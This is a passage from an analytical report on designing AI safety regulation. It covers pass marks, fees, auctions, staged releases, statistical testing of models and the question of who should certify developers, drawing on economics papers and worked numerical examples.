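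A less generous limited release does much better. If it were worth 0.1 of a full one and required a mark of only 0.3, the regulator could demand 1.92 for full release, and total welfare would be 1.60, still below 1.70 but far above 1.29. The high-cost developer needs only a small reward to stay in the regime because, in this example, evasion is worth barely more than not releasing. A developer that could earn more by evading would need a better offer, which would again lower the mark the regulator could set for the others.

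The kind of restriction matters more than its size. Capping the number of customers reduces benefit and harm together, whereas vetting them can reduce harm much further. Anterola and colleagues assumed that a release to vetted customers carried at most 9 per cent of the cyber exposure of a public one. If the first limited release kept 0.6 of the revenue and benefit but only 0.09 of the harm, the menu would give 2.33, which is more than separate marks would give if costs were known. The menu would beat the uniform mark as long as the limited release did no more than about 40 per cent of the harm of a full one.

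The 0.6 is invented, and a developer that mainly serves the general public might keep much less of its revenue if it could sell only to vetted customers. Still, the example is a reason to build a menu around who may use a model rather than how many people may use it. Such a menu would not help with accidents or loss of control, which can happen with vetted customers too.

### Charging for an easier mark

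A fee can sort developers with less waste than a limited release, because it only moves money from the developer to the public, while limiting a release deprives society of some of the benefit. Suppose the regulator allows every developer a full release and offers these options.

| Pass mark | Fee | Developer that chooses it | Its profit | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.75 | High-cost | 0.005 | 0.055 |
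| 1.4 | 0.38 | Middle | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 2.2 | none | Low-cost | 0.395 | 1.195 |

Total welfare is 1.76, slightly more than under the best uniform mark, and no developer is excluded. If excluded developers would otherwise evade the regime, the relevant comparison is with 1.29, so the gain is large.

The drawback is that the regulator sells permission to be less safe, as it does when it charges developers for falling short of a mark. The high-cost developer's model causes harm of 2.3, nearly three times as much as the low-cost developer's.

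The regulator also needs to know which cost levels exist, though not which developer has which. If the middle developer's k were 1.8 instead of 2, it would switch to the easiest mark, and total welfare would fall to 1.41. A uniform mark of 2 would do even worse in that case, because it would exclude that developer and leave a total of 1.10. A regulator unsure of costs would have to make the stricter options more attractive than they are in this table.

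### An auction for safety

In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since revised), Bornstein, Che and colleagues propose making developers compete to exceed the mark. The regulator announces a minimum level of compliance, a deadline, and a premium such as a tax credit or faster approval. Only the developer knows how much it would value releasing its model and winning the premium. It decides how much to spend on safety, then submits the model.

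The regulator tests every model and rejects those below the mark. It then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the premium to the developer of the safer model in each pair. The other developer may still release its model. Economists call this an all-pay auction because each developer's bid is the money it spends on safety, which it doesn't get back whether it wins or loses.

Without the premium, every developer that takes part would spend just enough to pass. With it, a developer's best bid is

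b = p + v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz.

Here p is the cost of reaching the mark, v is what the premium is worth to the developer, and F(z) is the share of its rivals that value the premium at less than z. No developer can gain by departing from this formula when all the others follow it, so it is a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose passing costs 0.5 and developers' values for the premium are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The formula becomes b = 0.5 + v². A developer that values the premium at 0.3 then spends 0.59 and beats 60 per cent of its rivals. Its chance of winning the premium is worth 0.18, and it spends 0.09 on extra safety work to get that chance. If it spent more, it would win more often, but the extra wins would be worth less than they cost.

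Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises compliance by 20 per cent and participation by 15 per cent. They calculated both gains from the equilibrium, assuming that developers' values follow either a uniform or a bell-shaped distribution, and did not observe any developers bidding. The 20 per cent is the increase in participating developers' spending on compliance, which need not make models 20 per cent safer.

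The gain in spending from the auction also depends on the mark, and is proportionally smaller when the mark is stricter. With uniformly distributed values, the paper's formula gives a gain of about 19 per cent when passing costs a quarter of the highest possible value, 12 per cent when it costs half and 10 per cent when it costs three-quarters. These figures are approximate, because the distribution behind them includes some developers who would profit too little to take part.

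The auction attracts more developers than the same mark with no premium only because the regulator is offering more. In the simple case above, the developer that values the premium at 0.3 gains 0.09 from the auction after its extra spending. If the regulator instead gave half the premium to every developer that passed, this developer would gain 0.15. This flat reward would attract more developers than the auction, but it wouldn't lead any of them to exceed the mark.

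Random pairing can also be unfair, since the second-safest model wins nothing if it is paired with the safest. The paper suggests repeating the draw many times and splitting the premium according to the results, or paying each developer according to its rank. Either would suit an industry with few frontier developers, where the outcome of a single draw depends heavily on luck.

### Can value stand in for cost?

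In Bornstein and colleagues' model, a given level of safety costs every developer the same, and developers differ only in what they gain from passing. In the worked example, they gain the same but differ in cost. This difference often doesn't affect predictions of what developers will do. A developer with revenue R makes a profit of R − s²/(2k). Multiplying that by k gives kR − s²/2, which is the profit of a developer with k = 1 and revenue kR. A developer that earns 1 and has k = 4 will therefore accept the same marks as one that earns 4 and has k = 1. If the second developer also values the premium four times as much, both will reach the same level of safety in the auction.

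The two developers still don't cost society the same, since the one with k = 4 spends a quarter as much to reach each level. The equivalence also requires that one developer's costs be a fixed multiple of the other's at every level of safety. This isn't true of a start-up that must first hire a safety team. Nor is it true of an open-weight developer that cannot get beyond a certain level however much it spends, and no premium would get that developer's model past a higher mark.

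A further assumption is that all developers' values come from the same distribution, so nobody knows beforehand who is likely to win. Real developers know a good deal about one another. Suppose two developers both know that the premium is worth 0.4 to the first and 0.1 to the second. By the standard theory of all-pay auctions, the first will spend 0.05 beyond the mark on average and the second only 0.0125, because the second doesn't compete three-quarters of the time. If the premium were worth 0.1 to both, each would spend 0.05 on average. Raising its value to one developer from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore reduces their combined extra spending from 0.1 to 0.0625. A premium that is worth most to the leading company could discourage the others from competing in the same way.

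The auction also treats safety as a single score that developers can raise by spending more. The supporting evidence comes from an experiment with image classifiers trained to identify gender in photographs. Raising the share of training pictures from an under-represented racial group from 5 to 50 per cent reduced a measure of the gap in error rates between groups from 22.55 to 9.38. More data costs more, so in this case spending made the classifier fairer, but it may not prevent a model from helping with cyberattacks as predictably.

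A frontier model also has many separate weaknesses, as the uneven results for GLM-5.2 showed. If the regulator averaged these results into one score, developers would spend their money wherever raising the score cost least. The paper allows the regulator to weight the components, but a weighted average still lets a good result on one danger make up for a bad result on another. Separate minimum marks for the most serious dangers would prevent that.

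A regulator that knows which cost levels exist may not need an auction. In the worked example, it could keep the mark at 2 and pay a bonus of just over 0.63 to any developer that reached 3. The low-cost developer would accept because it would have to spend only 0.63 more, while the middle developer would refuse because it would have to spend 1.25 more. Total welfare would be 2.08, compared with 1.70 without the bonus. The auction is more useful when the regulator has no idea how high to set the second level.

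### When a plain pass or fail is best

If the regulator can neither pay nor charge developers, it may do best with a single mark. In *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms*, Augias and Perez-Richet (2023) study an institution that selects candidates by a quality they can improve at a cost, as in university admissions or certification. They prove that, under their assumptions, a simple cutoff is best, even though making the chance of selection rise gradually with quality would give candidates above the cutoff a reason to keep improving.

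In the worked example, suppose the regulator approves every model that reaches a safety level of 2.37, and 60 per cent of those that reach only 1.55. The low-cost developer now aims for certain approval and raises its safety level from 2 to 2.37, which adds 0.17 to society's gain. But the middle developer settles for 1.55 and a 60 per cent chance of approval. Its safety work is wasted four times in ten, and the gain from its model falls from 0.60 to 0.09. Total welfare drops from 1.70 to 1.36.

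A 60 per cent chance of full release yields the same expected revenue, benefit and harm as a limited release worth 0.6 of a full one. The cutoff result therefore helps explain why the first menu performed so badly. A fee avoids this problem because the public receives what the developer gives up.

The proof assumes that candidates become rarer as quality rises, at least in the range the institution cares about, that the cost of improvement rises with the square of the improvement, and that each unit of quality is worth the same to the institution. The result is suggestive for AI rather than directly applicable, because the candidates start from different levels and face the same cost of improvement, whereas the three AI developers start from the same level and face different costs. The result also holds for an institution that counts the candidates' own costs, though such an institution sets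 a lower cutoff. The best cutoff also falls when improvement becomes more costly for everyone, but more candidates fail despite the lower cutoff.

Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, reach a related conclusion by removing the payments from Baron and Myerson's model. Under certain conditions, the regulator's best policy is a price cap that does not depend on the firm's report. They give conditions under which the cap should be high enough for even the highest-cost firm to stay in the market, and show that excluding such firms can be optimal when those conditions fail.

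Developers may have a reason to exceed the mark if buyers reward safer models. Xiao (2024), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, considers a certifier that cannot make payments but can decide how much to tell the market about each product's quality. Buyers pay according to the quality they expect. Producers differ in ability, which determines how much quality costs them, so this setting is closer to the worked example.

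If the certifier wants the highest average quality and doesn't use random ratings, the best system depends on how abilities are distributed. A plain pass or fail is best when most producers are near the top. If most are in the middle, the certifier should set a minimum and publish exact scores above it. If most are near the bottom, it should do the same with a minimum that everyone can meet. If producers form two clusters, a high pass, a low pass and a fail may work best.

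A low pass mark with published scores seems to suit an industry where a few developers are very good at safety and many are not, provided buyers will pay for what the scores measure. Buyers will hardly pay for protection against catastrophic misuse, so higher scores there would earn a developer almost nothing, and the regulator would have to rely on the pass mark itself. Xiao also finds that a deliberately noisy rating can raise average quality when a few producers are far more capable than the rest, so clear-cut grades are not always better.

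### A limited test before wide release

Developers may also hide how dangerous they think their models are. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that nobody knows how much harm a new system will do and that developers are more optimistic about it than the regulator. Making developers pay for actual harm would not correct their choices, because optimistic developers expect to pay little. A tax on expected harm could work if it corrected for each developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

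Under one proposed two-stage rule, the regulator does not ask developers what they believe. If the expected harm to society is lower than the benefit, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise it limits the release to a test group. After the test, it either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

The best size for the test group balances what the regulator may learn against the harm done during the test. Suppose that, in a population of 1 million, a test with 100,000 users would be certain to reveal the harm. In one version of the paper's formula, a test with a quarter as many users is half as likely to reveal it. If the expected future gain from the information, per member of the population, is a tenth of the immediate net harm from each additional user, the test should have 25,000 users. If the gain is a fifth of the harm, the test should have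 all 100,000.

The rule works without knowledge of developers' beliefs because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator. Each would like to release at least as widely as the limit allows, so they all run a test of exactly the permitted size. In the model, the rule achieves the best possible outcome as judged by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule will keep useful systems off the market.

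The test produces information that neither side had before. Guerreiro and colleagues stress that it is not a way of sorting developers, and the regulator would not learn from it what safety costs each one. A limited test also differs from the menu's limited release, which a developer could choose permanently to avoid a stricter mark. The regulator alone decides what follows the test, so a developer cannot get a full release by choosing an easier route.

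Britain's financial regulator set a precedent in 2015 when it introduced limited trials of new products, known as regulatory sandboxes. More than 50 regulators have since adopted them. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Claude Mythos.

The model assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users and that a developer can withdraw a system after the test. Proportional harm may fit scams and bad advice, but it fits biological weapons poorly, because one capable attacker in a test group of 25,000 is enough to cause the harm. For that risk, a regulator would want vetted testers instead of a random sample of the public.

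If a release is irreversible, as with open weights, the two stages become a single decision to allow or forbid it. An open-weight developer could first test its model as a hosted service and publish the weights only after approval. But that test would show how the model behaves with safeguards that users could remove once they had the weights.

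## How should the mark allow for noisy tests and developers who aim at it?

A test samples only part of what a model can do, so an unsafe model will occasionally pass. If passing is worth enough, a developer that knows its model is unsafe will pay for the test and hope to pass by luck. The regulator has to make that gamble unprofitable. It should also expect developers who know the mark to aim just above it, and some to inflate their results.

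### A false pass as a lottery ticket

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) analyses the gamble using drug trials. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug doesn't work expects to get back only $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to get back $50 million, so it does. If companies test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and an effective drug has an 80 per cent chance of passing, 56 per cent of approved drugs would be ineffective.

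Let C be the cost of applying, R the profit from passing before subtracting C, and α the chance that an unsafe model passes. A developer with an unsafe model expects to make α × R − C, so it has no reason to apply if

α ≤ C/R.

Suppose an evaluation costs an AI developer $2 million. If the developer would earn $50 million from a pass, the chance of a false pass must not exceed 4 per cent. If it would earn $10 billion, the limit is 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000.

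Meeting the stricter limit takes only about twice as many trials. As calculated earlier, a model that does harm in 1 trial out of 100 has about a 1 per cent chance of getting through 459 trials without doing harm, low enough to deter a developer with up to about $200 million to gain. Its chance of getting through 915 trials is about 0.01 per cent, which deters a developer with up to about $20 billion to gain. Doubling the trials makes the chance about 100 times smaller because each extra trial multiplies it by 0.99.

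Developers whose models only just fall short are harder to deter. Suppose the law requires 90 per cent of a model's answers to be safe, as China's standard does, and the regulator checks a random 1,000 of them. A model that answers safely 89 per cent of the time will reach 900 safe answers about once in six attempts. To keep the chance of a false pass below 4 per cent for a model that just misses the requirement, the regulator would have to demand 917 safe answers, and to keep it below 0.02 per cent, 933. An honest developer whose model is safe 92 per cent of the time would then pass 66 per cent of the time with a pass mark of 917, but only 7 per cent of the time with 933. The regulator could raise these pass rates without allowing more false passes by checking more answers.

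Limiting the false-pass rate to C/R removes the profit from a bad application, but it doesn't make the remaining false passes tolerable. For a developer with $10 million to gain, the limit is 20 per cent, which would be reckless for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator should therefore calculate one limit from the harm a false pass could cause and another from the developer's incentives, and use the stricter.

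Bates and colleagues prove that meeting the condition gives the regulator the best possible result in the worst case, when almost all applicants are bad. A regulator with good reason to think most applicants are honest could accept some breach of the condition.

Their drug figures suggest how much a company can stand to gain before a test stops deterring it from seeking approval for a useless drug. They assume that testing a drug costs $50 million. If approval requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing, which deters a company that would gain up to $80 billion. Requiring one trial with a stricter statistical threshold gives a placebo a 1 in 200 chance, which deters a company that would gain up to $10 billion. If success in either of two trials is enough, the chance is about 5 per cent and the limit is only about $1 billion. The calculation leaves out lawsuits,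 lost reputation and penalties for knowingly submitting a useless drug, all of which would further discourage bad applications.

### Scaling what the developer stands to lose

If every developer faces the same test and fee, the one with the most to gain has the strongest reason to gamble on a false pass. The regulator can give that developer a stricter test or make failure more expensive. If the chance of a false pass is 1 per cent, a developer that would earn $10 billion from passing must have about $100 million at risk to be deterred, and one that would earn $50 million must have about $500,000 at risk.

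Honest developers would also have to pay a fee of that size. A deposit that the regulator returns to every developer that passes would cost them much less. In the $10 billion case, with a test that costs $2 million, a deposit of $99 million is enough to remove the profit from gambling. An honest developer with a 98 per cent chance of passing would lose about $2 million of it on average.

But the developers with the most to gain don't always have the most cash. In July 2026 investors valued Z.ai at about 600 times its 2025 revenue. A deposit based on its revenue would have been far too small to deter it from gambling, given how much it stood to gain, and it might have struggled to pay a deposit based on its prospects. For such a company, a stricter test is probably the better remedy.

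The regulator may also not know what a pass is worth to a developer. Bates and colleagues propose a menu of licences, each of which caps the profit a company may make from the product. The company can choose any licence, as long as a product that should fail would earn on average no more than the cost of applying. In the AI example, a developer could choose a test with a 4 per cent chance of a false pass and earn at most $50 million, or one with a 0.02 per cent chance and earn at most $10 billion. A developer that expected to earn $10 billion would gain nothing by claiming to expect less, because it would have to give up most of its profit.

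The idea is elegant but hard to apply to AI. A company that sells many models and services together could move profit between them to stay under a cap. Profit is also a poor guide to harm. A developer that gives away its model's weights may earn almost nothing from a release that does enormous damage. Its reward may instead be influence or a higher share price, which a cap on profit does not limit.

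### Developers who are unsure or cautious

The condition C/R assumes that a developer knows whether its model is unsafe and cares only about its average profit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) drops both assumptions. In the paper's model, a developer has a belief about whether its product is safe but doesn't know for certain, and its decision to apply reveals something about that belief.

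It may not reveal much. Suppose again that applying costs $2 million, passing is worth $50 million, a safe model always passes, and an unsafe one passes 1 per cent of the time. A developer will apply unless it thinks its model is more than 97 per cent likely to be unsafe. If every applicant were that doubtful, 24 per cent of the models that passed would be unsafe, even though the test is four times as strict as C/R requires.

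The test therefore usually has to be even stricter. If releasing an unsafe model does 100 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, at most 1 in 101 models that pass should be unsafe. To guarantee that for any mix of applicants, the regulator would have to cut the chance of a false pass to about 0.04 per cent, roughly a hundredth of the 4 per cent limit.

Caution has the opposite effect, because a company that dislikes risk will gamble only if it thinks its chances are good. In one of the paper's drug examples, a trial costs $200 million, the company has $5 billion, an effective drug earns $50 billion and an ineffective one earns $800 million if approved. If an ineffective drug has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing, at most 56 per cent of approved drugs are ineffective when companies don't mind risk, and at most 31 per cent when they strongly dislike it. These limits assume the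 worst mixture of applicants, so the true shares could be much lower.

A regulator shouldn't count on such caution from AI developers. The results don't cover companies that like risk. A start-up close to running out of money may be one, since its owners can lose no more than they have invested.

The gap between the two drugs' earnings suggests another deterrent. A developer has less reason to gamble on an unsafe model if its faults will soon be found and the regulator will then withdraw it. If monitoring after release caught unsafe models once they had earned a tenth of the $10 billion, the limit for a developer that knew its model was unsafe would rise from 0.02 to 0.2 per cent. Good monitoring can therefore partly replace strict testing, though not for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

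### A menu of tests

Using one test for all developers is inefficient if they differ in how confident they are. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows how a regulator can offer several tests and let each developer choose one. Every developer has to meet the same safety requirement, but the tests differ in how much proof they require, unlike the menus in the previous section, which offered different levels of safety.

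Suppose a pass is worth $100 million and the regulator offers two tests, one strict and one easier. An unsafe model passes the strict test 1 per cent of the time and the easier test 5 per cent of the time. For a safe model, the pass rates are 60 per cent and 90 per cent. One developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its model is unsafe, and another puts the chance for its own model at 50 per cent.

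| | Confident developer | Doubtful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the strict test | 57% | 31% |
| Chance of passing the easier test | 86% | 48% |
| Most it would pay to switch to the easier test | $28.7 million | $17 million |

If the easier test costs $20 million more, the confident developer will buy it and the doubtful one will take the strict test. The regulator wants this split because the confident developer's model is less likely to need a strict test, and the main danger for that model is failing needlessly. The surcharge works because the easier test raises a safe model's chance of passing by 30 percentage points and an unsafe model's by only 4, so a developer that thinks its model is safe will pay more for the easier test.

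Shi and colleagues prove that a regulator that controls the test, the fee and the reward can always design such a menu, and then approve products as accurately as if it knew every applicant's opinion. The regulator can make the extra cost compared with a single test as small as it likes. If the market fixes the reward, as it mostly would for AI models, sorting works only if making the test easier helps good products more than bad ones.

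But the menu sorts developers by what they believe, so an overconfident developer would buy the easier test for a dangerous model. Guerreiro and colleagues assumed that developers are more optimistic than the regulator, and if that is right, the menu will be too lenient. The regulator also needs to know how often safe and unsafe models pass each test, which it rarely knows for AI. And it would have to explain to the public why a developer can pay for an easier test.

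### Developers who watch the results come in

A developer can also exploit a test by repeating it until it likes the result. If an unsafe model has a 1 per cent chance of passing each time, it has a 63 per cent chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. Paying the full cost of every attempt would make this a losing strategy, but it can be worthwhile if the developer pays once and can then repeat the test at no extra cost.

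Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, work out which rewards remain safe when the developer can stop testing at any time. The average reward for a bad product must not exceed the cost of entry, whatever rule the developer uses to decide when to stop. Their method keeps a running score of the evidence and pays the developer when the score reaches preset levels.

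For an AI test, the score could be the likelihood ratio from Kaur's example, inverted so that a higher score favours the developer. It starts at 1, rises by about half a per cent with each clean trial and halves with each harmful one. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, an unsafe model's score has at most a 1 in 40 chance of reaching 40 and at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000, however long the test lasts. In general, its chance of reaching a score of a is at most 1/a, so a reward of r for reaching that score gives the developer of an unsafe model at most r/a on average. The values of r/a for all the rewards must add up to no more than the entry cost.

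Suppose entry costs $2 million. The regulator could allow a release to vetted customers worth $40 million when the score reaches 40, and a full release worth another $1 billion when it reaches 1,000. Each milestone uses up $1 million of the allowance. If no trial does harm, the developer reaches the first milestone after 733 trials and the second after 1,372. The developer can stop or continue testing at any point without gaining an unfair advantage, so the scheme suits staged release.

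Rewards granted along the way have to be smaller than a single reward at the end, because the regulator can't take them back if later results are bad. A developer paid only at the end could earn 100 times the entry cost, or $200 million, for a final score of 100. Under one of the schedules that Chugg and colleagues describe, which pays as the evidence grows, the developer would have received $18 million by the time its score reached 100.

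The guarantee requires the developer to test the same model throughout. When a developer adjusts its model and tries again, as in China, the earlier evidence is about the old version. The score should go back to 1, and the developer should pay to enter again. Otherwise, a developer could build up a good score with a cautious model, then swap in a less safe one just before the milestone.

### When a checklist can be beaten by mixing models

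A regulator would like a scheme in which all developers that meet the requirement, and no others, want to apply. Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. (The set of failing models must also include its boundary, a technical condition.) Many sensible requirements, including most checklists, don't meet the mixture condition.

Suppose a model must block at least 90 per cent of harmful cyber requests and at least 90 per cent of harmful biological ones.

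| Service | Cyber requests blocked | Biological requests blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 85% | Fails |
| Model B | 85% | 99% | Fails |
| A or B at random, equally often | 92% | 92% | Passes |

The provider's service now meets both marks, although the provider has not improved either model. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a provider chose at random among three models that each produced a prohibited pattern of results. A regulator that checked only for the three separate patterns granted it a licence.

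No design of fees and rewards can avoid the problem, because the average reward from a mixture is the average of its parts' rewards. Suppose the fee is $2 million and the provider tosses a coin to decide whether model A or model B takes the test. If the mixture can expect to earn $3 million, the expected earnings of A and B must average $3 million, so at least one of them could expect to make a profit by applying alone. The regulator must therefore either let in a model that fails or keep out a mixture that passes.

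More evidence helps only partly. If the service chooses between A and B separately for each of several thousand questions, the regulator can recognise the mixture, since neither model alone blocks 92 per cent of both kinds of request. It could then license the mixture and reject either model on its own. But an attacker who could tell which model had answered might keep asking until the request reached the weaker one, so the regulator may not want to license the mixture.

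The conservative repair is to treat every mixture of failing models as a failure. In the example, a model could fail while blocking 100 per cent of one kind of request and just under 90 per cent of the other. Mixing two such models, one weak on each danger, can give any pair of results that averages just under 95 per cent, so the repaired rule requires an average of 95 per cent across the two dangers. A developer whose model blocks 94 per cent of both kinds of request would fail, although it beats each original mark by four points. The rule becomes stricter as the checklist grows. With ten dangers and a mark of 90 per cent for each, it would require an average of 99 per cent.

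A regulator could instead set a mark of 90 per cent for the average alone. That rule satisfies the mixture condition and is much easier to meet, but it would admit a model that blocks every cyber request and only 80 per cent of biological ones. For serious dangers, it would be better to keep the separate marks and make the provider reveal which models its service uses, so that the regulator can test each one. Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator sees only the service's answers, but a regulator with legal power over developers could require this disclosure.

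Where a requirement does meet the condition, a licence can sort real systems reasonably well. Singh and colleagues tried one on two image classifiers trained to tell land birds from water birds. The training pictures nearly always showed water birds on water, so a classifier could learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. The fee was 15 and the largest possible reward was 250. The classifier trained to avoid this mistake earned the maximum, and the other never recovered its fee. The task is much simpler than evaluating a frontier model, but the experiment used trained systems and not just invented probabilities.

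### Bunching just inside the mark

Developers who don't cheat may still do only what a published mark requires. The three-developer example assumed this, and it does no damage if the test measures the harm that matters. It becomes a problem when a developer can pass the test more easily than it can reduce the harm.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms that choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to breaking it openly. The firms learn from experience which strategies work and copy successful competitors. The paper counts the firms whose true conduct is just inside the legal limit, and compares vague rules with "computable" ones, which are precise enough for software to check.

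| Rules | Share of firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Precise and fixed | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Precise, revised after bad results | 0.409 | 0.194 |
| Precise, revised by a regulator that learns | 0.382 | 0.183 |
| Precise, revised, with measures against gaming | 0.380 | 0.177 |

Precise rules moved more firms close to the limit and increased harm by about 15 per cent. The clustering looked even stronger in the data the simulated regulator could see, where the share of firms near the limit rose from 0.281 to 0.403. Most of that increase came from clearer measurement, so a real regulator that saw test scores cluster just above its pass mark could easily overestimate how much developers had changed their behaviour.

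The measures against gaming were random variation in how close to the limit a firm could go before an audit, and a backstop that let the regulator intervene when signs of actual harm appeared, even if the firm was within the rule. Removing the backstop raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, whereas removing the random variation raised it only to 0.179. More audits without the backstop hardly helped. For AI, a comparable backstop would let the regulator reopen a pass when incidents or reports of misuse suggested that the model was more dangerous than its score indicated.

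The simulation is weak evidence about real companies because the costs and harms chosen for each strategy largely determine what the firms learn. Its precise rules also let firms adjust faster and copy each other more easily than its vague rules do, so the results don't isolate the effect of precision. Nor can the simulation settle how much vagueness harms honest AI developers, which can't plan their safety work if they don't know the mark. A reasonable compromise is to publish the mark and the dangers that the test covers, but keep the questions secret.

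### When developers can falsify the result

A developer may also try to improve its score without making its model safer. It could train the model on leaked test questions or submit a more cautious version than the one it plans to release. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies how an examiner should respond when applicants can secretly exaggerate their quality at a cost. The best test in this model sets a standard above the one the examiner cares about and gives some applicants who fall short a chance of approval.

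An invented example shows both features. Suppose the regulator wants a safety level of at least 2, a pass is worth 1, and inflating a result by one unit costs 1. If the mark is 2, a developer whose model is at 1.2 will spend 0.8 to make it look like a 2, and every model above 1 will pass. If the mark is 3, the models that pass will be those really at 2 or above, because developers with weaker models would have to spend more than a pass is worth. The waste falls on compliant developers, because those with models between 2 and 3 have to inflate their results to pass.

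Suppose the test can't measure anything above 2.5. With a mark of 2.5, every developer above 1.5 will inflate its result and pass. A developer at 1.9 would spend 0.6 to do so, for a net gain of 0.4. If the regulator gives models that honestly score 1.9 a 40 per cent chance of approval, that developer no longer gains by cheating, and its model is approved 40 per cent of the time instead of always.

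A regulator could hardly choose to give a chance of approval to a model that fails a test for help with biological weapons. For such dangers, it would do better to make falsification harder. Unseen tests, like those CAISI used on DeepSeek V4 Pro, are harder to train for. The regulator can also buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat the test on the public version. If inflating a result by one unit cost 4 instead of 1 in the example, a mark of 2.25 would be enough, and compliant developers would waste much less.

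### Raising the mark over time

A mark that was right when the regulator set it will not stay right as attackers find new methods, test questions leak, and safety work becomes cheaper. But if the regulator raises the mark whenever a developer does well, developers will avoid doing too well. Puller's ratchet effect, described earlier for innovations, applies to test results too.

In the previous section, a bonus of just over 0.63 was enough to bring the low-cost developer from a safety level of 2 to 3. But suppose the developer expects that if it reaches 3, the regulator will conclude it can afford more and give it a mark of 2.83 the following year. Its profit that year would then fall from 0.5 to zero. If it values next year's profit as much as this year's, it will need a bonus of more than 1.125 to reach 3. Without one that large, it stops at 2, and the regulator doesn't learn that it could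 have reached 3.

A fixed mark removes this fear, but it becomes too lenient as safety work gets cheaper. If the cost of that work halved for all three developers, the best uniform mark would rise from 2 to 2.83. Leaving it at 2 would cost society 0.31 a year, and more if models also became more dangerous.

The regulator could instead announce a schedule of increases. Developers would have no reason to hide good results, since nothing they did would change the next mark, and they could plan their safety research around the dates. But the regulator might forecast costs wrongly. If it raised the mark to 2.83 and costs had not fallen, the middle developer would have to leave and society would lose 0.27 a year. In this example, the increase is worth scheduling if the regulator puts the chance that costs will halve in time at 47 per cent or more.

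Adaptive revision doesn't rely on a forecast, and it is the only approach that can respond to a new kind of attack partway through a schedule. A simulation by He suggests that it may achieve less than hoped. Revising precise rules after bad results reduced harm only slightly, and firms stayed about as close to the limit as before. The regulator that learned from experience did better, but it changed the rules about 13 times as much. Such instability would be expensive for developers that spend months preparing for an evaluation.

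The ratchet is weaker if no single developer's results have much influence on the next mark. If the regulator raised the mark by only a third of the low-cost developer's improvement, from 2 to 2.33, that developer would lose 0.18 the following year instead of 0.5. With many firms, basing revisions on the average result would have this effect. But with only a few frontier developers, each would noticeably influence the average, so evidence from outside the evaluation is a better basis. The regulator could use records of real attacks, published research on how to defeat safeguards, and independent estimates of what safeguards cost.

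A schedule of increases to the pass mark, with a narrow exception for emergencies, seems best. The regulator would publish increases a year or two ahead, promise not to bring them forward because a developer had done well, and keep the power to act at once if attackers found a way round safeguards that had passed. It should also keep changing the questions, as China's standard requires at least monthly. This stops developers from preparing for the old questions and doesn't make the mark stricter.

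## Who should set the mark and certify that it is met?

The body that sets the pass mark need not be the one that tests whether a model meets it. A government has the best claim to decide how much harm the public should tolerate, but it needs developers and outside evaluators to help turn that decision into a test. Private certifiers can do the testing, provided developers can't choose an easier mark. The schemes that two American states and the White House adopted in 2026 mostly let them do so.

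### Knowledge, incentives, speed and accountability

Developers usually know much more about their models than regulators do. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that traditional government regulation is unlikely to adapt well or quickly enough to frontier AI. But governments can build expertise, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro show.

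An industry body can draw on its members' knowledge, including what safety work costs, which is very hard for a regulator to find out. A developer can probably tell when a rival exaggerates its costs, but it has little reason to say so unless it wants a stricter mark, because a regulator that thinks safety is expensive will be more lenient with everyone.

Independent evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have the technical skill, but the developer decides what they may see. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to bring evaluators inside their companies. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), nobody has settled who will fund the evaluators, how much access they will have or to whom they will report. OpenAI recently dismissed three employees, two of whom believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.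 OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. If employees are afraid to talk to evaluators, a legal right of access may matter as much as technical skill.

Each kind of body also has its own incentives. A government agency may be too strict, because the public will blame it for a disaster but seldom for a useful model that never appeared. It may also be too lenient if the government wants the country's companies to win a race. An industry body depends on its members for money. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry. Developers would at first share models with it up to 30 days before release, and passing its assessment could later be required for release in the American market. He wants independent experts on its board instead of company executives, though developers would help design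 the first tests.

His model is FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerages. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects*, a hostile account of the proposal, notes that FINRA's members paid $958.8 million of its $1.62 billion operating revenue in 2024. It also cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read all of FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch called the bankers' self-regulation a failure, though the number may be low partly because they broke few rules.

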